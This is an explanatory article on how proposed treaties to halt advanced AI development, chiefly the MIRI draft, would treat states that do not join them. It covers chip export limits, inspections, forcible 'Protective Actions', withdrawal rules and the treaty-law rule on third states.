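# How treaties to halt AI development would apply to states that do not join them

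## Why a halt treaty must deal with states that stay outside it

A halt treaty is an international agreement whose parties stop AI training or research beyond limits that the treaty sets. Its usual purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. No halt treaty is in force as of December 2026, so discussion of how one would work relies on drafts. One of the most detailed is the MIRI draft, a model treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from ASI. The first version came out in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The second version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature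 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), followed in November and proposed a coalition led by the United States and China.

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. Most treaties can still work when some states stay out. If a country ignores a convention on road signs, for example, it mainly inconveniences its own visitors. But supporters of a halt treaty fear that even one country outside it could build the AI system that all the members had agreed not to build.

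The MIRI draft mostly limits computing. Developers train large models on AI chips, processors designed for training or running AI models, and measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need monitoring and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is more than ten times the proposed limit. The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Parties would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab owns about that much hardware.

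An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At half that speed, 16 chips would take about four years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, while 1,000 would take a little over three weeks. At the same unit price, 1,000 chips cost about $30 million, which most governments could afford. Exceeding the ceiling is still far short of building ASI, but Scher and colleagues set it low because, they concede, nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

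### Where proposals for limits stand in late 2026

Official and company proposals are much vaguer than the MIRI draft and contain little about states that stay outside an agreement. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will seek during its G20 presidency in 2027: human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and public benefit. None deals with a country that declines to sign.

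On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on those limits and loosen them as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for international standards under American leadership, and Altman had urged the UN Security Council to back shared standards.

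American politicians are divided over international control of AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would ban superintelligence at home and have a new federal AI department work with the State Department toward international bans. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

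The clearest rule for outsiders is in an older bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. The bill would stop the building of AI data centers in the United States until national safeguards exist. It would also ban American exports of AI computing hardware to countries without their own safeguards, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). The bill is domestic legislation and needs no treaty, but its export ban is an early form of the chip controls in the MIRI draft.

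### Who counts as an outsider

A state is a party to a treaty if it has consented to be bound by it, usually by ratifying it, and the treaty is in force. A signatory has signed the text, which for most large treaties announces an intention to join but does not yet make the state a party. A non-party is any state that the treaty does not bind, including a signatory that never ratified. Writers on AI often don't distinguish these terms carefully. MIRI's researchers, for instance, use "signatory" and "party" interchangeably.

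Outsiders come in four kinds, and they raise different problems.

- **A state that never joined.** India, Israel and Pakistan have this relation to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Such a state has promised nothing, and it keeps whatever chips and researchers it has.
- **A state that signed without ratifying.** Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and has not ratified it. The law of treaties puts a thin interim duty on such a state, which is much less than the treaty itself would demand.
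- **A state that withdrew.** North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. With AI the danger is larger, because the founding members would be the countries with the most chips. MIRI, in an essay on non-parties, calls the risk from departing states "outsized" for this reason, and the draft would make them help dismantle their own capacity before they go.
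- **A state that hosts other people's data centers.** Suppose an American company owns a large data center in a country outside the treaty. The host government may have no AI program, yet the chips on its soil could outnumber those of a state that does. Washington could order the company to stop, but it could not send an inspector through the door without the host's permission, and the host might seize the building.

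A treaty that deals only with states that refuse to join would not cover the last two kinds of state, which may well be the ones with the hardware.

### The argument that one outsider is enough

The main argument is that a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that how a dangerous product should be regulated depends on whom it harms. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he would leave the matter to them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so cities and countries can each try their own rules. A product that kills people on the other side of the planet calls for treaties, and he puts superintelligence in that class. If data centers were legal only in Iceland, he argues, a superintelligence built there would still kill people everywhere else.

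Yudkowsky thinks a partial halt would achieve very little. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would only briefly delay the catastrophe he predicts, since researchers elsewhere would make the missing discoveries. Closing a coal plant, by contrast, leaves less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere whatever other countries do. The eradication of smallpox is a closer comparison, because the campaign could not stop until the last country was free of the disease.

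Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would last until the next developer reached the same level, likely in a couple of years. These are rough estimates of the time needed to reach the 2025 frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to ASI.

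MIRI also argues that careful governments and companies would stop first, leaving less careful ones in the lead. On this view, a treaty that only some states join could increase the danger.

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries," but they don't expect every country to join from the start. They think a determined coalition around the United States and China could bring in most other states and suppress dangerous development in the rest. Members would therefore have to work out what they can do about a country that has not agreed to the halt.

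### The 2023 TIME article

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME magazine in March 2023, called on governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI training. Yudkowsky also wanted them to cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, track every GPU sold, and make immediate multinational agreements so that the work could not move abroad. If "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster," he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

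The exact wording matters because people have misquoted the passage ever since. It concerns a country outside the treaty, so the proposal goes beyond punishing members that cheat. Building a cluster is enough to trigger action, whether or not anyone has begun to train a dangerous model on it. Copies of the article differ slightly in a nearby sentence, but the words about the outside country are the same. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quotes the nearby sentence as allowing no exceptions "for governments and militaries," while the copy on the forum LessWrong reads "for anyone, including governments and militaries."

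Yudkowsky returned to the passage in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He denies ever calling for "bombing" or "nuking" data centers. He writes that a conventional missile would be enough, and he regards the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons as one of the great achievements of the postwar period. He defends force by states, under rules that everyone can learn in advance so that they can avoid it. He rejects any reading of the article as encouragement to private violence, which he thinks could not work because other companies would buy the chips and continue.

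Yudkowsky's main example is again a state outside the treaty, North Korea. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he thinks diplomats should tell its government plainly to shut the site down or see it destroyed by conventional weapons. He would accept this even though he believes North Korea has about 50 nuclear bombs, which he doubts it would use in response. He wants the threat stated early because wars have started when one government misread another's resolve. He cites Hitler's reading of British warnings over Poland and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

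This answers the charge that he was inciting vigilantes, but it does less to justify attacking a country outside the treaty. Citizens can be expected to obey a law because they live under it, whereas a state that never accepted the treaty has only been warned by other states. A clear warning may well make a war less likely, but it doesn't show that the attack would be lawful.

The essay also offers slight evidence that the argument about outsiders has influenced legislators. Yudkowsky recalls telling the backers of a national ban on new data centers that a superintelligence can kill you just as easily from another country. They later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulation. He doesn't name the bill, but his description fits the one from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

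### How dangerous, and how near?

An obvious objection to the TIME article is that it asks people to risk a real war over a hypothetical machine, and Vice said roughly that. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued more precisely that nearly everyone would find the proposals deranged if the risk from ASI were around 1%, and nearly everyone would support them if it were above 50%.

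The objection has two parts, and multiplying them makes the disagreement easier to see. The risk that an outsider adds is roughly the chance that it builds ASI while the halt lasts, times the chance that this ASI causes a catastrophe. Take an outsider with a 2% chance of getting there. If ASI is 50% likely to be catastrophic, the outsider adds a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and many people would accept sanctions or worse to remove it. If the figure is 1%, the outsider adds 1 in 5,000, and a war to prevent that looks like a terrible bargain. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

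Expert opinion doesn't settle the first part. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the responding AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year. Such estimates fall between the commenter's two extremes, where people can reasonably disagree about how much force is worth using. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is far above the risk governments tolerate from nuclear plants. That is a good reason to want a treaty, but it doesn't settle how much members should risk to enforce it against non-members.

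The sceptic has a stronger case that the danger is not near, and MIRI concedes much of it. A country without many AI chips could not finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time. Better algorithms might eventually make up for the missing chips, but MIRI expects that to take a poor and isolated state many years. Iceland therefore illustrates where the harm would fall, but it is unlikely to be the state that causes it. The outsiders to worry about are the few with large stocks of chips, or with a way to rent or smuggle them. MIRI therefore calls it vital that the states holding most of the chips join. A shortage of chips also becomes less of a barrier over time, because every advance in algorithms or chip design shrinks the cluster that an outsider needs.

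### Damage from outsiders that never come close

A state outside the treaty can weaken it without coming close to building artificial superintelligence (ASI). In an essay, MIRI describes several ways this could happen. MIRI argues from incentives and offers no measurements, so the essay is better evidence that these pressures on the treaty would exist than of how strong they would be.

A member that wants to cheat could run forbidden research in a country outside the treaty, where inspectors may not enter. Even if no member does this, each has to wonder whether another is, and that suspicion weakens the trust that keeps members in the treaty. Researchers can also move to countries outside the treaty. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a small number of them could make a large difference to a program that starts with little, and their home countries would lose them.

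Commercial interests also discourage membership. Companies in party states would bear monitoring and compliance costs that rivals in non-party states would not, and companies losing customers to those rivals would have good reason to lobby against membership. Companies outside the treaty would lobby their governments to stay out because they could profit from working close to the limit. MIRI suggests that this reluctance could spread from careless firms to responsible ones that have to compete with them.

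If states stay outside the treaty, its members have to monitor them, including the harmless ones. Monitoring costs the most at the beginning, when there are many countries to watch and few members to share the expense. The burden is heaviest for small states, which have smaller economies and less developed intelligence services. The cost falls as more states join, but at first it may be too high to attract them unless the founding powers pay.

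The gravest of these dangers is that a member quits the treaty. If members learn that an outsider is racing to build superintelligence, they will probably try to sabotage the project. But a member that has its own chips and is unsure whether the sabotage will work may decide that racing is safer than waiting, and its departure gives the next member the same reason to leave. Enforcement against outsiders must therefore be credible to members too, or they will stay ready to quit.

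The same worry already affects the debate, although no treaty exists yet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic set a similar condition in February, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Roll Call reported that Casar told reporters some people inside and outside the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement first.

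## What the draft treaties say about non-parties

Six of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles contain most of its provisions on non-parties. Nearly all the duties in these articles fall on the parties, who agree on how to treat non-parties. Whether any of the provisions could bind a non-party is a separate question of treaty law.

The two versions of the draft treaty set much the same rules for non-parties, in nearly the same words, but very different bodies would apply them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September 2025 version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, would set up an agency with every party as a member. It comes with a warning that its writers are "not well-versed in international law." In the November version, Scher and colleagues replaced the agency with a coalition that the United States and China would run together. Its Executive Council would set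 policy, and its Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

### Article I: the general duty

Under Article I, each party bans ASI development on its own territory. It also promises to assist, or not impede, "reasonable measures by other Parties" to prevent such development in states outside the treaty.

The "or" makes this a light duty, since a party can satisfy it by standing aside. MIRI confirms in its summary that no party has to enforce the ban on outsiders. But a party may not obstruct others' measures. If the coalition cut off an outsider's chip supply and a neighboring party let the same chips through its free port, the neighbor would presumably be in breach. A party that honored a defense pact with an outsider under attack might be too. The draft doesn't define "reasonable," so a party that objects to a measure would have to argue before the Executive Council that it is unreasonable.

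Scher and colleagues modeled the article on Article I of the NPT, in which nuclear-armed states promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to acquire nuclear weapons. They wanted something stronger, because a promise not to help other states doesn't stop those states from acting on their own.

Under the second paragraph of Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips or chip factories that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them. Taken literally, this bars a non-party from owning any sizable cluster, but the draft has no routine procedure for taking away chips a non-party already has. For example, a non-party that bought 5,000 chips before the treaty and uses them only to run existing chatbots would, in the parties' view, have no right to them, but it could keep them unless someone decided that it was working toward ASI.

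### Article VI: chips and the machines that make them

Article VI prohibits parties from selling or transferring AI chips or chipmaking equipment without authorization from the Technical Body, which then tracks the goods. Chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, while sales to a non-party state have a presumption of denial, meaning they are refused unless the applicant can justify them. The presumption of denial also applies to any entity located outside a party state, so an American company running a data center in a non-party country would face it even if the United States had joined.

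The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter. In the November version, every member of the Executive Council must agree even to a sale between parties, after an assessment of whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory keeps producing new ones. They worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. For a similar reason, the council may limit how many AI chips the parties make each year.

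Article VI also covers chips that have nothing to do with AI. Its fifth paragraph applies to every "advanced" chip, which the draft defines as one made on a 28-nanometer or newer process (smaller numbers mean newer generations of chipmaking technology). The 28-nanometer generation went into mass production in 2011, so the definition includes the main processor of almost any smartphone on sale today. Parties can trade these chips freely among themselves. Selling them to a non-party requires authorization, with no presumption for or against approval, and so does selling the equipment to make them. The paragraph doesn't mention finished goods such as phones and cars, and a real treaty would have to specify whether the rule covers them.

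This restriction would cover far more than the most advanced AI chips, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts at less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips. It is probably this broad because, as Scher and colleagues say when they define their terms, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and people can repurpose hardware that wasn't designed for AI. As a result, even a harmless country outside the treaty would need the coalition's permission to buy parts for ordinary electronics.

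Non-parties would still have one legal route to computing power. Article VI restricts the sale of chips but not their rental, so a company in a non-party could use chips in a party's monitored data center over the internet. Scher and colleagues accept this because inspectors would monitor how the chips are used. They add that the coalition could later ban remote rental to non-parties, or even cut off their access to AI models.

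Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China is unlikely to accept it as a state party. If the coalition treated it as an ordinary non-party, Article VI would cut its factories off from the equipment they depend on. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's relation to the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan might then follow the AI treaty's rules as a non-party, but the draft has no clause for such a case.

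### Article VIII: research help

Article VIII prohibits parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing banned research. Prohibited acts include funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. The article doesn't mention non-parties, but it has no geographic limit, so it covers help to a laboratory in an outside state. The ban on publishing has the widest effect, because a paper that anyone can read helps outsiders as much as members.

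A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, decides which research to ban and which only to monitor. Under the November version, either the United States or China could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each state is responsible for the part under its own jurisdiction, so if the chips were in a non-party, the other two governments would still have to stop the parts under theirs.

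The ban is much broader in the September version, which restricts training methods suited to consumer hardware, all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and almost any improvement in the methods for building frontier AI. The November text covers only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification, so non-parties would lose access to less research.

Both versions do little about researchers who emigrate. The September version would let the agency monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who had worked on restricted topics, while the November version covers only their employment status. Neither forbids anyone to move. A party has to prevent banned research within its jurisdiction, but a citizen who takes a job in a non-party's laboratory is, for practical purposes, outside it. Governments can make laws that apply to their citizens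 abroad, but nothing in the draft clearly requires them to.

### Article X: watching and inspecting

Under Article X, parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to cooperate in detecting dangerous AI work in non-party countries. Scher and colleagues thought it unnecessary to require this cooperation, because any state able to spy on an ASI project would already have strong reasons to do so. Parties must not, however, interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring.

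That is convincing for the United States and China, but less so for smaller members. The Technical Body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to those two countries, and has no such duty to anyone else. A smaller member that wanted to know whether a neighbor outside the treaty was dangerous might have to rely on what the two countries chose to tell it.

Whistleblowers could tell the coalition things about a non-party that satellites would miss. Article X protects people who report, in good faith, activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, and it requires parties to offer them and their families asylum and safe passage. The protection isn't limited to citizens of parties, so an engineer at a non-party's secret data center would seem to qualify.

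The inspection rule is less clear about non-parties. When the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours. The word "nation" seems to include non-parties, but the surrounding provisions are written as if the inspected state is a party. The inspected party must approve the inspectors, and the limit of 20 inspections a year applies to a party's territory. The rule is modeled on one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand inspections only of other members. A non-party could refuse an inspection, and the draft sets no specific penalty for refusal.

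### Article XII: what can set off an attack

Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against "a Party or a non-Party." The term covers sabotage, seizure or military action to stop ASI development. The draft bases these actions on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that legal basis is doubtful.

A party may act where there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at ASI in violation of the treaty's limits. A definition in Article II makes this condition much easier to meet. Any AI development that exceeds the training limits without the Technical Body's authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." A non-party will normally have no authorization, so a training run there above 10^24 FLOP would count as an attempt to build ASI, whatever its real purpose.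 The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times that much compute to train, and a company in a non-party that repeated the run would meet the test. For further training of a model that existed before the treaty, the limit is ten times lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

The assumption concerns training, so owning chips does not trigger it. The text is narrower in this respect than Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, where building a GPU cluster was enough. But Scher and colleagues make the difference less clear in their notes, where they list the ability to possess chips "without a protective response from other states" among the benefits of joining. This suggests that a non-party with a large cluster could face such a response even if the cluster were idle.

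Any party may act on its own without a prior vote, but none is required to. Each party judges for itself whether the evidence is credible. A party that acts can sabotage the work with cyber operations, seize chips, disable a facility, or destroy the hardware by military force.

Force is meant to be the last resort. Parties should first try other means, and the draft lists trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It doesn't require all of these or set a minimum time for them to work. It also makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations," which could cover almost any large case, because by Scher and colleagues' own figures 10,000 H100 chips could pass the training ceiling in little more than a day.

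The attacker must minimize harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the action as a pretext for annexing territory, changing the regime or taking resources. When the action starts, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it commits to stop. This gives the government of the state under attack a way to end the action. The action must stop when the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

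Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions. A non-party's allies within the treaty would therefore have already agreed not to retaliate on its behalf.

Most arms treaties leave threats of this kind implicit. Scher and colleagues state theirs explicitly because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the conditions, and because members can hold an attacker to written limits, though that depends on who would enforce them.

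### Who reviews an attack

In both versions, the Executive Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards and decides whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. The council itself changed completely between September and November.

The September version gives this body 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that the parties elect for two-year terms, spread across the world's regions. It decides by majority and no member has a veto, so if all 15 voted, eight could find against the United States or China. It reports on each action to a conference of all the parties.

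In the November version, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. These are also the two states most likely to carry out an attack. If the United States destroyed a data center in a non-party country, a finding against it would need the American vote, because the text does not require an attacker to recuse itself. This version also drops the conference of the parties, and with it the duty to report. The council can admit more members, but each new member would also have a veto.

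Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council is realistic, since no agreement would work without both powers, and that it would respond more quickly. Those are fair arguments for letting it set training limits or approve inspections. But it is close to worthless as a check on the use of force, at least when one of the two powers is the attacker.

Under the consensus rule, China or the United States could also block a challenge inspection in a friendly country. Neither could block an attack, because both versions require a vote for inspections but not for attacks.

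If the council did find an abuse, it could impose extra monitoring on the attacker, make it give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Article XI lets "any Party" complain about the misuse of Protective Actions, but it doesn't give non-parties that right. A non-party that lost a harmless data center in an attack based on faulty intelligence would have to find a party willing to complain for it, and the draft provides for no compensation.

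### Article XV: a state that leaves

A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, wording the draft takes from earlier arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those months, it must either send every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and its chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. After that it is a non-party, and Article XII still applies to it.

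Scher and colleagues write that these duties go further than any they could readily find in past withdrawal clauses. They admit that it would be hard to hold a departing state to them, as North Korea's exit from the NPT shows. A government that has decided to race for ASI is unlikely to ship its chips abroad before withdrawing.

The article works especially badly if one of the two founding powers withdraws. If the United States gave notice, a council made up of the United States and China would have to approve the new location for the American chips, and either country could veto any plan. After the United States left, China would be the only member unless others had joined by then, and the draft has no rule for a single remaining member.

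Scher and colleagues describe stronger measures that they chose to leave out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently. New chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several parties, so that a departing country's chips would stop working. Or members could put their most important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. All three measures would work without the departing state's cooperation, whereas Article XV as written depends on it.

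### Proposals that ask less of outsiders

Other designs are much gentler toward non-parties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) draws on the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also proposed in 2023. It sets the same ceiling as the MIRI draft, 10^24 FLOP. It would enter into force after two ratifications, so almost every state could be outside it at first, yet it has no clause specifically about non-parties.

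The closest provision to a rule on non-parties in Miotti's draft treaty is a duty to report. Parties must tell the UN Security Council about any individual or group, inside or outside their territory, that they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI, and must investigate credible threats. They must also prohibit the transfer of AI systems above the ceiling, which would keep finished models from non-parties. Parties must declare where their large concentrations of advanced hardware are, and the preamble supports efforts to safeguard the chip trade, but no article limits chip sales to non-parties. A state can leave the treaty on six months' notice and keep everything it has. Any action against a non-party would be up to the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

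Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement relies only on restricting chip exports. It would allow large training runs under supervision, so it is not a halt treaty. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check whether countries follow them. Participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Because access would depend on compliance rather than on having signed, a state that signed and then ignored the standards would lose its supply too. A country that later complied could have its case reassessed.

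The refusal comes only in the last of four phases. Before then, participants would register every top chip, record who holds it and build security features into new ones. Belfield suggests that one such feature, a limit on how fast chips exchange data, could allow some exports to countries that would otherwise get none. Buyers could use the chips individually but not combine them for a large training run. The MIRI draft has no such intermediate option, although the presumption of denial leaves room for exceptions.

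Belfield thinks a small group is enough to make this work, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects China, which has the second-strongest AI industry and is trying to make its own chips, to be outside the agreement, at least at first. MIRI's plan instead has China as one of its two leaders. Belfield accepts that his scheme would encourage smuggling and add to tension with China. Big buyers without effective rules of their own, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might also resent it. He responds that American export controls already exist and are likely to stay, and that his version at least gives the excluded countries a way back in.

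Two other proposals, neither of them for a halt, would press outsiders through trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an organization that would certify countries' AI rules. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. The import ban would work even on a country that makes its own chips, if it wants to sell abroad. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) describes a club of the United States and its allies. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and coordinate so that nonmembers could not undercut them.

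### The American data center bill

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is the only one of these texts to have reached a legislature. From the day the bill became law, its fourth section would require the secretary of commerce to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without "comparable" laws. The section does not provide for licenses or waivers.

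The bill compares other countries' laws with ones that the United States itself has not passed. These laws must ensure that the government reviews and approves AI products before release and that the gains from AI benefit workers. They must also ensure that new data centers do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, that local communities can reject them, and that they create union jobs without public subsidies. Hardly any country could meet these requirements now, so the export ban would probably cover most of the world at first. The ban has no end date, so it would also outlast the moratorium on American data centers, which ends when Congress passes these laws and says so expressly.

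The list would work poorly as a rule for countries outside a halt treaty because it sets no limit on training. A country could meet every condition and keep training more powerful models, as long as a regulator approved each one before release. A ban on all large training runs wouldn't be enough to pass, since the country could still fail for not requiring its data centers to create union jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders's office nonetheless presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race, including a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet."

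The bill is better targeted than Article VI of the MIRI draft in two ways. First, it defines hardware as semiconductors and any product that contains them, but bans exports only for AI uses, so a non-party could still buy phones. Second, it covers transfers inside a foreign country, so American chips already abroad could not legally pass to a new owner for AI use. Article VI has no rule for chips that a non-party already holds. The bill's definition of an AI data center would need fixing, because it applies only to the section on American construction, and the export section uses the term without defining it.

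The bill's chances look poor. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reported that most lawmakers of both parties have rejected the idea of a moratorium. Democratic Senator John Fetterman refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China." An export ban only partly answers that objection to a pause in one country, because China can keep building with the chips it has and those it makes.

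### The designs side by side

| Proposal | Who counts as an outsider | What outsiders lose | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, September 2025 (If Anyone Builds It) | Any non-party | AI chips, chipmaking equipment, help with a broad range of research; other advanced chips need permission | 15-member council, by majority | Any party may act alone; council reviews afterwards |
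| MIRI draft, November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | Any non-party | The same, with a narrower research ban | US-China council, by consensus | Any party may act alone; council reviews afterwards |
| Compute-cap treaty (Miotti) | No special rule | AI systems above 10^24 FLOP | UN Security Council receives reports | No provision |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Any state not found compliant | Large quantities of top AI chips | Participating states, on an agency's findings | No provision |
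| Data center moratorium bill (U.S. Senate) | Any country without comparable laws | American computing hardware for AI use | US secretary of commerce | No provision |

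## Whether a non-party can be bound without its consent

A treaty generally cannot bind a state without its consent. The third-state rule says that a treaty creates no duties or rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party, unless that state agrees. It is set out in Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty on how states make, apply and leave treaties. A country outside a halt treaty therefore has no duties under it, even if the members think its data centers are dangerous. Most ways around the rule require the outside country to agree at some point. The main exception is an order from the UN Security Council, which is binding under the UN Charter, a treaty that nearly every state has joined.

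The Vienna Convention had 119 parties in May 2026, not including the United States or France. Their absence matters little here, because the third-state rule is also customary law. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a short guide to the convention, goes further and calls the convention arguably binding on all states. More precisely, the customary rules bind all states, and the convention records many of them.

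A 1932 case between France and Switzerland shows how the rule works. After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers had France and Sardinia keep their customs posts back from the border around Geneva, creating free zones where the city could trade with the neighboring countryside. In 1919, Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles declared these arrangements out of date and left France and Switzerland to settle the matter. France argued that the article had abolished the zones, or at least obliged Switzerland to help abolish them. Switzerland was not a party to the treaty, and the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected both arguments. It held that Article 435 bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it. The Swiss government had set out its acceptance in a note of May 1919, which expressly refused to give up the zones.

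The other case concerned a non-party's rights. Germany had disposed of state property in Upper Silesia, including a nitrate factory, before the area passed to Poland. Poland objected that this broke promises Germany had made to the Allies in the 1918 armistice and a protocol signed soon afterwards. The court held in 1926 that Poland could not rely on agreements to which it was not a party. A digest of the judgment, *Case Concerning Certain German Interests in Upper Silesia* (2021), lists it under the effect of treaties on third parties.

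The Polish case makes it harder for a non-party under attack to rely on the treaty. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, the MIRI draft's limits on an attacker could give that non-party rights only if the parties intended them to, and the draft lets only parties complain of misuse. A non-party would probably have to rely on the UN Charter and the laws of war instead.

### What members may agree among themselves

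Members can still greatly affect an outsider without giving it any duties. They may promise one another to do anything each was already free to do, even if this harms the outsider. For example, if ten countries may each lawfully refuse to sell chips to an eleventh, they may sign a treaty to refuse together. The treaty would change only what the ten owe each other, even if the eleventh lost its whole AI industry as a result.

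Trade is the easiest case. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state need not keep trading with another longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or some other specific legal duty requires it. But many countries have such treaties. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when two states share an earlier treaty and only one of them joins a later treaty on the same subject, the earlier treaty governs their relations. A member of an AI treaty that had promised open trade to a non-member would still be bound by that promise, which is why trade bans in past treaties raised questions under trade law.

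The test is therefore whether a measure would be lawful toward the outsider if the halt treaty did not exist. Applied to the MIRI draft, it gives these results:

| Clause | Lawful toward a non-party without the treaty? | What the clause does to the non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Article I: only parties may own large AI clusters | No general rule of law stops a state owning them | Creates no duty; states the members' policy |
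| Article VI: refuse chips and chipmaking equipment | Usually, subject to trade treaties | Cuts its supply |
| Article VIII: withhold research help | Usually, subject to other agreements | Cuts it off from banned research |
| Article X: watch by satellite, request information | Generally yes | It may ignore the request |
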